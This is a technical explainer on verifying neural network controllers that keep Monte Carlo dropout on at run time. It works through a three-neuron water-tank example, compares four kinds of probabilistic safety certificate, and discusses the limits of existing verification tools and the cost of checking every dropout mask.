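# Verifying controllers that use Monte Carlo dropout

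## How a dropout controller works at run time

A Monte Carlo dropout controller is a neural network that controls a physical system with a random selection of its neurons switched off, so the same sensor reading can produce different commands. The designer sets the probability that each neuron drops out, so the probability of every pattern of switched-off neurons can be calculated by multiplication before the system runs. Verifying the controller means using those probabilities to prove, or to estimate with a stated confidence, how likely the system is to reach a state it must avoid, such as a car leaving the road or a tank overflowing.

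Control engineers call the physical system the *plant*. A sensor reads the plant's state, the controller turns the reading into a command, the command moves the plant to a new state, and the cycle starts again. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, write one turn of this loop as

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ; π)

where xₜ is the state at step t, π is the neural controller, and f bundles the controller together with the physics. The loop is what makes a controller harder to check than, say, an image classifier. A classifier that errs on one picture starts afresh on the next, whereas a bad command leaves the plant in a worse place and the network has to act from there.

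Many neural controllers use the ReLU (rectified linear unit) neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant (the bias), and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise: h = max(0, w·x + b). A hidden layer is a row of these neurons. The last layer computes only a weighted sum of the hidden outputs, which is the command. Once training has fixed the weights, the same reading always produces the same command unless the computation includes a random step.

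### Dropout in training, and dropout left on

Dropout began as a remedy for overfitting, in which a large network memorises its training examples instead of learning the pattern behind them. Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee (2019), in *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, trace it to a 2012 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, who left out each neuron with probability 0.5 at every training iteration and used all the neurons at test time. This keeps a neuron from depending on any particular other neuron, which may be missing at the next iteration.

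For a layer with outputs h₁, …, hₘ and dropout rate p, each output passes through one more step:

h̃ᵢ = zᵢ · hᵢ / (1 − p)

Here zᵢ is 0 with probability p and 1 with probability 1 − p, independently for every neuron. The list z = (z₁, …, zₘ) is the *mask*. A neuron kept 80% of the time contributes, on average, only 0.8 of its output, so dividing by the keep probability 1 − p = 0.8 restores the average to hᵢ. The documentation for the *Dropout* layer in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, says that in training mode the layer draws new independent zeros on every forward call and scales by 1/(1 − p), and that in evaluation mode it leaves the input unchanged. With dropout off, the software therefore runs the *mean network*, in which every neuron is present and unscaled. An older convention leaves the training outputs alone and multiplies by 1 − p at test time. Labach and colleagues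 note that the effect is the same, but anyone verifying a network has to know which convention was used to train it, because an extra factor of 1/(1 − p) on every neuron makes a different controller.

Monte Carlo dropout keeps applying random masks after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed running the network T times on the same input, with a new mask each time, and averaging the outputs. They justify this by interpreting dropout as approximate Bayesian inference over the weights. In practice, keeping the masks on can take only one software setting. Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, ran their steering network in training mode. A network trained with dropout is a dropout controller only if it also uses random masks at run time. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play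 for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) uses five dropout passes to generate rewards while simulated drivers learn, but deploys the policy as a standard single-pass network, so ordinary verification tools for deterministic networks apply to it.

### Masks and their probabilities

Fix a mask, and what remains is an ordinary deterministic network, a *subnetwork* of the original. If m neurons are subject to dropout there are 2ᵐ masks, and because the switches are independent, a mask with k neurons off has probability

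P(z) = pᵏ · (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ᵏ

The source code of a dropout controller specifies the distribution of its dropout noise. The distribution of noise in a control system is rarely known this precisely. Everett and colleagues, for example, assume only that sensor noise and disturbances to the plant stay within known limits, and don't specify a distribution.

What m counts is independent switches, which need not be the same as neurons. Amini, Soleimany and colleagues (2018), in *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control*, switch off whole feature maps in the image-processing layers of a steering network, so that one switch governs a whole grid of neurons and the list of masks is much shorter than the neuron count suggests. They also use different rates in different layers, in which case each switch contributes its own factor to the product. (Their p is the probability of *keeping* a unit, while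 PyTorch's is the probability of dropping it. The literature has no settled convention, and a reader who mixes up the two verifies the wrong network.)

Even a modest controller has too many masks to check one by one. *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Polevoy, Capalongo and colleagues, 2026) uses a control network with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons and a dropout rate of 10%. Each of the 512 neurons can be kept or dropped, which gives about 10¹⁵⁴ masks. The most likely mask keeps every neuron, and its probability is only 0.9⁵¹², or roughly 4 × 10⁻²⁴. Nearly every pass through the network therefore uses a subnetwork that has not been run before.

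*Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Hausknecht and Wagener, 2022) measures how often the subnetworks disagree by passing the same state through a network under two random masks. For a small three-layer network choosing among four discrete actions, the two passes preferred different actions 18% of the time at a dropout rate of 0.1 and 51% of the time at 0.25. These networks were untrained, so the figures are weak evidence about finished controllers, though Hausknecht and Wagener report that the effects grow during training. They also found that dropout is rare in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and that none of the six popular software frameworks they surveyed supported it. Dropout controllers are a minority, and are more common where a network learns to steer from recorded examples.

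### From random passes to one action

The plant needs a single command per step, and there are several ways to get one.

The simplest way to run a dropout controller is to act on the output of one random pass. Gal and Ghahramani did this with a simulated agent that collected rewards in a two-dimensional world, drawing one dropout mask each time it chose among five actions. The agent passed an average reward of 1 within 25 training batches, while the usual exploration rule took 175. After about a thousand batches it seemed to stop improving, which they attributed to the random moves it was still making. The randomness that helps a controller explore while it learns remains in its commands afterwards.

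Averaging T passes makes the command less variable, but it is still random for finite T. The average's standard deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, and an unlucky set of masks can still put the average far from its expected value. As T grows, the average generally does not converge to the mean network's output. For example, a second-layer ReLU neuron might subtract 1 from a single dropout input of size 1, at dropout rate 0.2. In the mean network it outputs max(0, 1 − 1) = 0. With dropout on, its input is 1.25 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so it outputs 0.25 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, and the average tends to 0.2. A proof about the mean network therefore does not automatically apply to the average of many passes, let alone to a single pass.

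When the controller chooses from a fixed set of actions, it can run T passes and take the most likely class. Michelmore and colleagues use a vote, steering by the class that ranks first in the most passes. The vote is very stable when one class wins nearly every pass but close to a coin toss when two classes are tied, so the result is most random near the boundaries between decisions.

In another arrangement, the mean network sets the command, and the random passes only drive a warning light. The dropout masks then never affect the plant, so the verification problem is the same as for an ordinary deterministic network controller.

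### Why engineers accept the randomness

Designers use the spread of the outputs from the random passes to estimate, with little computation, when the network may be unreliable. Loquercio, Segu and Scaramuzza (2019), in *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, explain why this should work. A large network develops redundant representations of situations that were common in training, so switching off part of it hardly changes the output. It lacks this redundancy for rare situations, so the outputs scatter. The passes can run in parallel, and the method needs no change to training. It works even on a network trained without dropout, because Loquercio and colleagues switch dropout on afterwards and search for a suitable rate. Ledda, Fumera and Roli (2023), in *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that the usable range of rates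 is then narrow, because predictions deteriorate quickly at high rates and the spread nearly disappears at very low ones.

Several physical systems use the signal:

- Amini and colleagues trained a network to steer a Toyota Prius and proposed blending its command with the human driver's, giving the human more weight as the variance across passes rises.
- In *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), a surgical robot's network produces 100 random predictions of how the gripper should move, with dropout on the last layer only.
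- Polevoy and colleagues fly a small fixed-wing drone with a planner that simulates about a thousand trajectories per round and gives each its own mask, which adds no passes because the planner had to run the networks for every trajectory anyway.

The drone's planner computes statistical upper bounds on the cost of a flight and on the chance of a collision. In an earlier simulation with a model rally car, the bound on expected cost held in every planning interval when the calculation sampled dropout masks, but failed in 65.49% of intervals when it ignored them. The reference values came from simulations that also sampled masks, so the test shows only that a guarantee has to include the randomness in the system. It does not show whether the masks capture the network's real errors. The aircraft receives the planner's optimised command rather than the raw output of one random pass through the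 network.

The spread is a rough measure of uncertainty. *Active Learning for Optimal Experimental Design* (2026) describes a method that steers a building's energy system towards inputs where the spread is largest, to learn more about the system. The paper warns that the spread depends on a well-tuned dropout rate and may understate uncertainty far from the training data.

### A tank with three neurons

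A water tank makes all of this small enough to check by hand. The tank has height 1 and its level is x. At every step 0.5 flows in and the controller drains an amount u, so the next level is

max(0, x + 0.5 − u)

and a level above 1 is an overflow. The controller has three hidden ReLU neurons, which output x, 1 − x and 1 (the last has weight zero on the level and a bias of 1). All three are subject to dropout at rate 0.2. Training left output weights of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, and dividing by the keep probability 0.8 turns them into 1, 1 and 0.25 whenever dropout is on. Hence

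u = z₁·x + z₂·(1 − x) + 0.25·z₃

With dropout off, the trained weights apply as they stand, and u = 0.8x + 0.8(1 − x) + 0.2 = 1 at every level. The mean network drains twice what flows in and can never cause an overflow. With dropout on there are eight subnetworks:

| Mask (z₁, z₂, z₃) | Probability | Drain u |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.512 | 1.25 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.128 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.128 | x + 0.25 |
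| 0, 1, 1 | 0.128 | 1.25 − x |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.032 | x |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.032 | 1 − x |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.032 | 0.25 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.008 | 0 |

The mask that keeps everything drains 1.25, whereas the mean network, which behaves as if every z were 0.8, drains 1. Mask 1, 1, 0 also drains 1, but only because of these particular weights. The mask at the bottom of the table, drawn one time in 125, shuts the drain completely, and a tank more than half full then overflows immediately.

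Because u is a weighted sum of the switches, its average over all masks is exactly 1 here, the same as the mean network's drain. At level 0.9, the drain from a single pass has a standard deviation of 0.38. Averaging ten passes reduces this to 0.12, but the drain then depends on which of 8¹⁰ (about a billion) possible sequences of masks was drawn.

### The vocabulary of verification

To *verify* a controller is to prove that the closed loop meets a written requirement, such as "the level never exceeds 1", for every starting state in a given set, not just the simulated ones. Much of the work is computing the *reachable set*, which contains every state the plant can occupy after t steps. Everett and colleagues define it step by step, beginning with the set of starting states and passing the whole set through the loop once per step. For the tank under its mean network, the levels from 0 to 1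 map to the levels from 0 to 0.5, and those all map to 0. None of these sets contains a level above 1, so the requirement holds for every starting level from 0 to 1.

Verifiers can rarely calculate the exact reachable set for a real network, so they compute a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. If the larger set does not overlap the forbidden region, the real system cannot enter that region. A method that guarantees this containment is called *sound*, even if its bounds are loose.

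A loose bound can make a proof fail even when the controller is safe, as the mask 1, 0, 1 shows. Its drain is x + 0.25, so the next level is exactly 0.25 wherever the tank started. A verifier that bounds the drain and the level separately finds only that the drain lies between 0.25 and 1.25. It then combines the fullest tank with the smallest drain and gets a possible next level of 1.25. This is a false alarm, because the smallest drain occurs only when the tank is empty. Everett and colleagues identify this kind of pairing as a source of needlessly pessimistic bounds, and one of their remedies is to split the starting set into pieces. Splitting it here into levels up to 0.5 and levels from 0.5 upwards gives a bound of 0.75 for each piece, which proves the subnetwork safe.

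When all eight masks are possible, the exact set of levels reachable in one step from a starting level between 0 and 1 runs from 0 to 1.5. A tighter bound cannot rule out overflow, because overflow can actually happen. But a check that considers only which outcomes are possible gives the same verdict whether the drain shuts once in 125 steps or once in a billion.

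## What a safety certificate for a random controller can state

A certificate for a dropout controller has to bring in the probabilities of the masks, and there is more than one place to put them. Let u(x, z) be the command that the subnetwork with mask z gives in state x. Let X be the set of states the certificate has to cover, S the set of safe commands, and δ the failure probability the designer is willing to accept. A certificate can then make any of four statements:

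- (a) Every mask is safe on all of X: u(x, z) ∈ S for every z and every x in X.
- (b) A random mask is safe on all of X with probability at least 1 − δ: P(u(x, z) ∈ S for every x in X) ≥ 1 − δ.
- (c) At each single x in X, a random mask is safe with probability at least 1 − δ: P(u(x, z) ∈ S) ≥ 1 − δ, for every x in X.
- (d) The mean action is safe on all of X: E[u(x, z)] ∈ S for every x in X, where E averages over the masks, weighted by their probabilities.

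Statements (b) and (c) use the same words in a different order. In (c), the state comes first, and the controller then draws a mask, which only has to work for that state. In (b), the controller draws the mask first, and that one mask must work for every state in X, including the worst state for that mask.

All of this comes from work on Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of one fixed value for each. Random masks are one way to get such a distribution. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) defines (b) and names it probabilistic safety. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2019) had already estimated the probability of the opposite kind of event, that at least one input in a set changes the network's prediction.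 Its tests included Monte Carlo dropout networks.

For a dropout controller, (a), (b) and (c) are equivalent if δ is zero, but they can differ if the designer accepts some risk. Every mask has a nonzero probability of being drawn, so when δ is zero, a single mask that fails at a single state makes all three false.

### Why the probability in (b) never exceeds the one in (c)

Pick any state x₀ in X. A mask that is safe at every state in X is certainly safe at x₀, so the masks that count towards (b) are a subset of the masks that are safe at x₀. A subset cannot be more probable than the set that contains it. This is true whichever x₀ we pick, including the worst one, and therefore

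P(u(x, z) ∈ S for every x in X) ≤ min over x in X of P(u(x, z) ∈ S)

Wicker and colleagues give the same inequality for general weight distributions. It means that a proof of (b) at some level is also a proof of (c) at that level.

The reverse need not hold, and the gap between the two probabilities can be close to 1. Ten neurons with a dropout rate of 0.5 have 1,024 equally likely masks. Suppose each mask fails only on its own small set of states, and no two of these sets overlap. At any one state, at least 1,023 of the 1,024 masks are safe, so (c) holds with probability 0.999. But every mask fails somewhere, so the probability in (b) is 0. The two probabilities are equal only if there is a single state at which all the masks that fail anywhere fail together.

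### The four statements on the tank

For the water tank, take the property "u is at least 0.5 for every level from 0 to 1". Since 0.5 flows in at every step, a controller with this property never lets the level rise. The property is stricter than "no overflow", because a nearly empty tank can safely rise a little, but it is easy to check against the eight drains. Masks 1, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 0 always drain at least 1. Each of the other six fails at some level:

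| Level x | Masks that drain less than 0.5 | Probability that a random mask is safe |
|---|---|---|
| from 0 to just below 0.25 | 101, 100, 001, 000 | 0.80 |
| from 0.25 to just below 0.5 | 100, 001, 000 | 0.928 |
| exactly 0.5 | 001, 000 | 0.96 |
| from just above 0.5 to 0.75 | 010, 001, 000 | 0.928 |
| from just above 0.75 to 1 | 011, 010, 001, 000 | 0.80 |

Statement (a) is false. The probability in (b) is 0.512 + 0.128 = 0.64, the combined probability of the two masks that never fail. The value for (c) is the smallest entry in the last column, 0.80. Statement (d) holds easily because the mean action is 1.0 at every level.

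The difference between 0.64 and 0.80 comes from masks that fail at opposite ends of the tank. Masks 101 and 100 drop the neuron that outputs 1 − x, so the controller drains too little when the tank is nearly empty. Masks 011 and 010 drop the neuron that outputs x, so it drains too little when the tank is nearly full. The failure probability at each end is 0.2, which includes 0.04 from masks 001 and 000, which fail everywhere. Together the failing masks have probability 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.04 = 0.36, but they do not all fail at any single level. This controller would therefore meet a required probability of 0.75 under (c) but not under (b).

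The mean action in (d) can be safe while many masks are unsafe, as here, where one draw in five drains too little at either end of the tank. It can also be unsafe when every mask is safe. For example, if a car has to go round an obstacle and every mask steers firmly left or firmly right, each mask avoids the obstacle but their average drives straight into it. This can't happen if S is convex, meaning that any average of safe commands is safe. An interval such as "u is at least 0.5" is convex, and so are the safe sets that Wicker and colleagues consider, which they define by linear constraints.

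They also use (b) to bound the mean: if safe means "the output is above a", then the mean output is at least a times the probability in (b). This is Markov's inequality, which requires an output that is never negative, so it applies to a drain but not to a steering angle, which can be negative. For the tank, it guarantees only that the mean drain is at least 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32, which is too weak to establish (d).

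### Which statement suits which controller

Engineers would most like to have statement (a), but it almost never holds for a controller that uses dropout. In a plain layered network, one of the possible masks switches off a whole layer, so no sensor information reaches the output and the command is constant (0 in the tank). Statement (a) can therefore hold only if one fixed command is safe in every state of X, and a plant with that property has little need for a controller. In a layer of 256 neurons with a 10% dropout rate, like those in the drone planner's control network, the probability of switching off the whole layer is 10⁻²⁵⁶, which is negligible in practice. Statement (a) does have the advantage of not depending on the random number generator. A software fault that reuses the same seed at every start would invalidate (b) and (c) but not (a).

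*Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) argues for (c) over (b). It objects that (b) gives the probability that one randomly drawn set of weights behaves safely on every input, whereas in practice people run a Bayesian network by averaging its predictions over many sets of weights. The paper argues that it is enough for the constraint to hold with the required probability at each input separately, which is (c), and describes this as less restrictive and more practical.

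It is less restrictive, by the inequality above, but the reason they give supports (d) better than (c). If a controller acts on an average, its safety depends on where the average lies, and the share of individual masks that are safe is only a rough guide to that. When the tank is empty, a single pass drains too little with probability 0.2, whereas the average of ten passes does so about once in 3,000 decisions. Berrada and colleagues' experiments on random networks fit this reading, since the properties they verify are bounds on an expected output. For finite T, (d) is still an idealisation, because it ignores the small chance that the average drains too little. A designer who cares about that chance has to apply (c) to the average itself, treating the ten masks as one long mask.

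Statement (c) exactly fits a controller that draws a fresh mask at every step and acts on that single random pass. The current state depends only on earlier masks, and the new mask is independent of them, so the bound 1 − δ applies again at each step, though the risks accumulate over a long run.

Statement (b) is still the right choice when one mask has to serve for many states, as with a held mask, which the controller draws once and keeps for the whole run. A manufacturer who gave each of 1,000 tanks its own permanent mask should expect about 360 to have some level at which the drain is too small. Using the figure of 0.80 would give only 200. Statement (b) is also the right choice if an opponent can probe the controller between draws and then choose the worst state for the current mask.

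Trying to prove (b) also makes sense before anyone has decided how the controller will use its passes, because a proof of (b) covers (c) as well. Cardelli and colleagues stress that their measure assumes no particular decision procedure on top of the network. However, a controller can miss (b) by a wide margin and still be acceptable in use.

Readers can't tell these statements apart by their names. In *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024) call (b) "probabilistic robustness" and list "probabilistic safety" and "adversarial robustness" as other names for it, citing Berrada and colleagues for the last. But Berrada and colleagues note that the property they study differs from the one in Wicker and colleagues' work. Readers can tell the statements apart by whether "for all x" is inside or outside the probability.

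### Tools that verify the mean network instead

A verification tool that removes the dropout layers checks only the mean network, so it verifies none of the four statements. For the tank, it would find a drain of exactly 1 at every level and pass the controller with a margin of 0.5. But the real controller runs with dropout on, and it drains too little in up to one step out of five.

On the tank, this result happens to agree with (d), but the two can disagree when there is dropout in earlier layers. The ReLU neuron from earlier outputs 0 in the mean network but 0.2 on average over masks. Given the requirement "output at most 0.1", the tool would approve a controller whose mean action breaks it.

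Dropout can be removed before the network reaches the verifier. Many tools exchange trained networks as ONNX files. In ONNX's specification of the *Dropout* operator, dropout is random only if the file sets an input called training_mode to true. By default it is false, and the operator ignores the dropout rate and passes its data through unchanged. (In the two oldest versions of the operator, dropout is random by default.) When dropout is off, the operator can still return a mask of all ones, which looks like the tank's mask 1, 1, 1. But the operator also skips the division by 0.8, so the tank would drain 1 instead of the 1.25 it drains under that mask.

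MathWorks' *estimateNetworkOutputBounds*, the reference page for a function that bounds a network's outputs over a range of inputs, has listed the dropout layer as supported since the R2023a release, but this most likely means that the bounds are for the mean network. The page gives restrictions for some layers but none for dropout, and it doesn't explain how the function handles the randomness. MathWorks' *Dropout Layer*, a page on the equivalent block in the company's simulation software, states that at prediction time the layer's output equals its input and the block "has no effect".

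NNV, an academic verifier, has no dropout layer. Its guide, *Supported Architectures & Layers*, lists 48 layer types, including a generic placeholder for imported layers that NNV doesn't support. The guide doesn't specify what a placeholder computes. If it passes its input through unchanged, an imported dropout controller becomes its mean network in NNV too. The guide also compares NNV with 13 other verifiers on ten features, but randomness inside the network isn't one of them.

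*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer feature of NNV that encloses the outputs of all networks whose weights lie within given intervals. Dropping a neuron is equivalent to setting its outgoing weights to zero, so intervals that run from zero to the full scaled weight would cover every mask. However, intervals carry no probabilities, so this method could prove at most (a). The intervals would also be much wider than those in the paper's tests, which moved the weights of a single layer by at most 0.4% of that layer's weight range. With a movement of 0.2% in one layer, the method certified 69 images out of 100.

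The other feature is a probabilistic mode, whose probabilities are easy to confuse with those in (b) or (c). It samples *inputs* and guarantees with 99.9% confidence that a new input from the same distribution gives an output inside the computed set with probability at least 99.9%. This guarantee covers typical states, whereas (c) covers the worst state in X. Cardelli and colleagues doubt that such guarantees suit safety-critical systems, because the inputs that cause trouble often make up a negligible part of the input space.

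Some research methods keep the randomness. Cardelli and colleagues repeatedly sample a mask and verify the resulting subnetwork, and Berrada and colleagues bound the average output of image classifiers with dropout left on. For any other tool, a quick test is to run the exported file several times on the same sensor reading. If the outputs are identical, either the file fixes its random seed or dropout is off, and the tool would verify a different controller from the one intended for use.

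## Checking every mask exactly

A verifier that handles only deterministic networks can still verify a dropout controller if it gets the subnetworks one at a time. For statement (b), where one random mask has to be safe on the whole set of states X, the procedure is:

1. List all 2ᵐ masks and compute the probability P(z) of each.
2. For each mask, write out the subnetwork as an ordinary network: multiply the outgoing weights of neuron i by zᵢ/(1 − p) and delete the dropout layer.
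3. Run a deterministic verifier on that subnetwork, over all of X.
4. Add up the probabilities of the masks that the verifier proves safe.

Step 2 also prevents tools from silently replacing a dropout controller with its mean network, because the file no longer contains a dropout layer.

The accuracy of the sum depends on the verifier. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) distinguishes complete verifiers, which return either a proof or a counterexample given enough time, from incomplete ones, whose loose bounds can leave a property undecided. With a complete verifier and no time limit, the sum in step 4 is exactly the probability in (b). Otherwise some masks may stay undecided, and a sound certificate has to count them as unsafe. A second sum, over the masks with a counterexample, gives an upper bound. If A is the probability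 proved safe and B the probability proved unsafe, the true value lies between A and 1 − B.

### The tank's eight masks

For the water tank, the requirement "u is at least 0.5" gave 0.64. Avoiding overflow is a weaker requirement. From any level between 0 and 1, the next level must not exceed 1. Substituting each subnetwork's drain into x + 0.5 − u gives the following.

| Mask | Probability | x + 0.5 − u | Highest next level | Verdict | Probability proved safe so far |
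|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.512 | x − 0.75 | 0.25 | safe | 0.512 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.128 | x − 0.5 | 0.5 | safe | 0.640 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.128 | 0.25 | 0.25 | safe | 0.768 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.128 | 2x − 0.75 | 1.25 | overflow | 0.768 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.032 | 0.5 | 0.5 | safe | 0.800 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.032 | 2x − 0.5 | 1.5 | overflow | 0.800 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.032 | x + 0.25 | 1.25 | overflow | 0.800 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.008 | x + 0.5 | 1.5 | overflow | 0.800 |

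The probability that a random mask never causes an overflow in one step is exactly 0.8. The four masks that can cause an overflow all drop the first neuron, which increases the drain as the tank fills, and they all cause one when the tank is full. Because all four overflow at the same state, the probability in (c) is also 0.8. A verifier that bounded the level and the drain separately would repeat its false alarm on mask 1, 0, 1, raise another on 1, 0, 0, and certify a probability of only 0.64.

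"Exact" here means exact for a network that computes with real numbers. The deployed network uses 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) cites work showing that these rounding errors can invalidate many safety proofs. Verifying the actual code is not yet a reliable alternative. In the paper's tests on 912 examples, eight tools that analyze the code averaged 11% correct verdicts and 3% wrong ones, and gave no verdict on the rest.

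### What a long list costs

At one second per mask, checking the tank's controller takes eight seconds. A controller with 20 dropout neurons has 1,048,576 masks, which would take about 12 days to check, and one with 30 would take 34 years.

One second per check is optimistic for all but very small networks. Wei, Marzari and colleagues (2024), in *ModelVerification.jl*, compared four tools on 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 13,000 parameters each. The average time to check one property on one network ranged from 3.3 seconds for the fastest tool to 13.6 for the slowest. At 3.3 seconds per check, checking every mask for 20 neurons takes 40 days. The checks are independent, so they can run in parallel. But each extra neuron doubles the number of masks, so a thousand machines can handle only about ten more neurons in the same time.

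Running every subnetwork takes much less computation than verifying every one. In *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks*, Warde-Farley, Goodfellow and colleagues (2013) trained 350 small classifiers with two hidden layers of ten ReLU neurons and ran all 2²⁰ masks of each on every test example. This was feasible because each mask needs only one pass through a tiny network per example, whereas a verifier has to cover a continuous set of states. The mean network made about as many errors as the average over all the subnetworks, with no statistically significant difference on any of seven tasks. That is good evidence for using the mean network when average accuracy matters. It doesn't carry over to safety, where a few bad masks matter. The tank never overflows under the mean network, but it does under masks with a combined probability of 0.2.

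### Shortening the list

Tjeng and colleagues call a ReLU neuron *stably inactive* if its input is never positive anywhere in the set under study. Such a neuron outputs zero whether or not dropout removes it, so the verifier can ignore its switch, and each ignored switch halves the list of masks. Neurons that are always active also make ordinary verification easier, but they don't shorten the list, because dropping one changes the command. In the second hidden layer and beyond, a neuron's input depends on the masks of earlier layers, so the neuron counts as inactive only if its input is never positive under any of those masks.

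Splitting X into pieces and checking each piece separately can help, because more neurons are inactive on a small set of states than on a large one. For (c), the answer for X is the lowest answer among the pieces. For (b), the failure probabilities of the pieces have to be added, because different masks may fail in different pieces. For the tank and the requirement "u is at least 0.5", splitting at level 0.5 still gives the exact 0.80 for (c), but it gives 0.60 instead of 0.64 for (b), because the sum counts twice the masks that fail in both halves.

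When a network uses dropout only in its last hidden layer, as the surgical robot's does, only that layer's neurons have switches, so there are fewer masks to check. Everything before that layer is also the same for every mask, so the verifier can compute the bounds on the hidden neurons once and reuse them. In one of Tjeng and colleagues' tests, on an image classifier, computing bounds took 3.44 of the 3.52 seconds spent per image. If the time for a controller's checks were divided the same way, reusing the bounds would cut the time for a million masks from six weeks to about a day. A last layer of 100 neurons would still have far too many masks to check.

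The third saving comes from checking the likely masks first. Below a dropout rate of 0.5, a mask with fewer neurons off is always more probable than a mask with more, so the best order starts with the mask that keeps everything, continues with those that drop one neuron, and so on. Take 20 neurons at a rate of 0.1. The number of masks that drop at most four neurons is

1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845 = 6,196

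and together they carry 95.7% of the probability. Checking them takes under two hours at one second each. If they are all safe, the controller satisfies (b) with probability at least 0.957, because the million or so unchecked masks can cost at most 4.3 percentage points even if every one of them is unsafe. A designer who needs 99.9% has to go up to seven dropped neurons, which means 137,980 masks and 38 hours. Random checks on the leftover masks can narrow the gap further, at the price of a confidence level.

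The saving depends heavily on the dropout rate. At 0.2, the same 6,196 masks carry only 63% of the probability, and at 0.5 they carry 0.6%, because all masks are then equally likely. The saving also shrinks as networks grow. The drone planner's control network has 512 neurons and a dropout rate of 0.1, so a typical pass drops about 51 of them, and covering even half of the probability takes about 10⁷¹ masks.

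### Masks as extra inputs

Instead of building a separate network for each mask, we can build one network that takes the mask as an input. Let h be the value a neuron computes before its ReLU, and let M be a number at least as large as h can ever get. Then

z · ReLU(h) = ReLU(h − M(1 − z))

If z = 1, the subtracted term vanishes and both sides are ReLU(h). If z = 0, the right-hand side is ReLU(h − M), which is 0 because h never exceeds M. The switch has become one more input to the neuron, with weight M, and the neuron's bias falls by M. The factor 1/(1 − p) goes into the outgoing weights as before. A dropout network with m switches thus becomes an ordinary ReLU network with m extra inputs and no extra neurons. In the tank, no neuron's value exceeds 1, so M = 1 works for all three:

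u = ReLU(x + z₁ − 1) + ReLU(z₂ − x) + 0.25·ReLU(z₃)

A single query to a complete verifier now determines whether some x in X and some mask z, a list of zeros and ones, give an unsafe command. If no such pair exists, statement (a) holds. Otherwise the verifier returns an example, such as a full tank with all three neurons off.

Since (a) almost always fails for dropout controllers, the query is more useful with a limit on how many neurons are off. For the 20-neuron network, the constraint z₁ + … + z₂₀ ≥ 16 restricts the query to the 6,196 most likely masks, and one successful proof certifies the same 95.7%. If the verifier finds an unsafe mask instead, we can record its probability, add a constraint that excludes it, and run the query again. The number of queries is one more than the number of unsafe masks. Without a limit on drops, the tank needs five queries instead of eight checks, and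 they give the exact failure probability of 0.2. This method works well only when unsafe masks are rare.

The verifier must restrict each switch to exactly 0 or 1. Tjeng and colleagues turn verification into a *mixed-integer program*, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, so each switch can be a variable limited to 0 or 1. They already use one such variable for each neuron whose input can be positive or negative, with inequalities containing the neuron's upper and lower bounds. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) describes this "big-M" formulation as the most widely used for ReLU neurons. A verifier that accepts only ranges for its inputs needs another way to exclude the values between 0 and 1. Manino and colleagues do this by adding a small piece of network and a condition on its output. For example, if z is the switch's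 value, z − ReLU(2z − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so requiring it to be at most zero allows only 0 and 1.

Numerical tolerance can still let a false mask through. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes rules under which a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly, but the tool still gets full points if the outputs miss their conditions by up to 0.0001, so a switch at 0.00005 would pass. Rounding the switches to the nearest mask and running that subnetwork on the same state fixes this.

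A single query can still take a long time. *Reluplex* (2017) proves that checking a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance. Current tools still do well on many instances. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, computes bounds on a graphics processor and splits the problem into cases where the bounds are too loose. For smaller networks it also uses mixed-integer programming. Solving can be much faster when the values of M are tight. When Tjeng and colleagues computed their bounds for all valid images instead of the small region they were verifying, the mean solving time rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds. Dropout makes tight values harder to get, because in deeper layers M has to hold for every mask of the earlier layers.

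### Why the exact probability is hard

A query finds out whether an unsafe mask exists. Adding up the probabilities of all the unsafe masks is harder, even for a single linear neuron in a single state. Suppose the command is

u = w₁z₁ + … + wₘzₘ

where wᵢ ≥ 0 is what neuron i contributes in that state, and the controller fails if u is at most T. At a dropout rate of 0.5 every mask has probability 1/2ᵐ. The failure probability is therefore the number of subsets of the contributions that add up to at most T, divided by 2ᵐ. Counting those subsets is the counting version of the knapsack problem: in how many ways can we choose items whose total weight stays within the capacity T?

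This problem is *#P-complete* (pronounced "sharp-P"). The class #P contains problems of counting solutions that a computer can check quickly, such as counting the ways to satisfy a logical formula. A problem in #P is #P-complete if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Nobody knows a fast method for any #P-complete problem, and one would also solve every problem in NP quickly.

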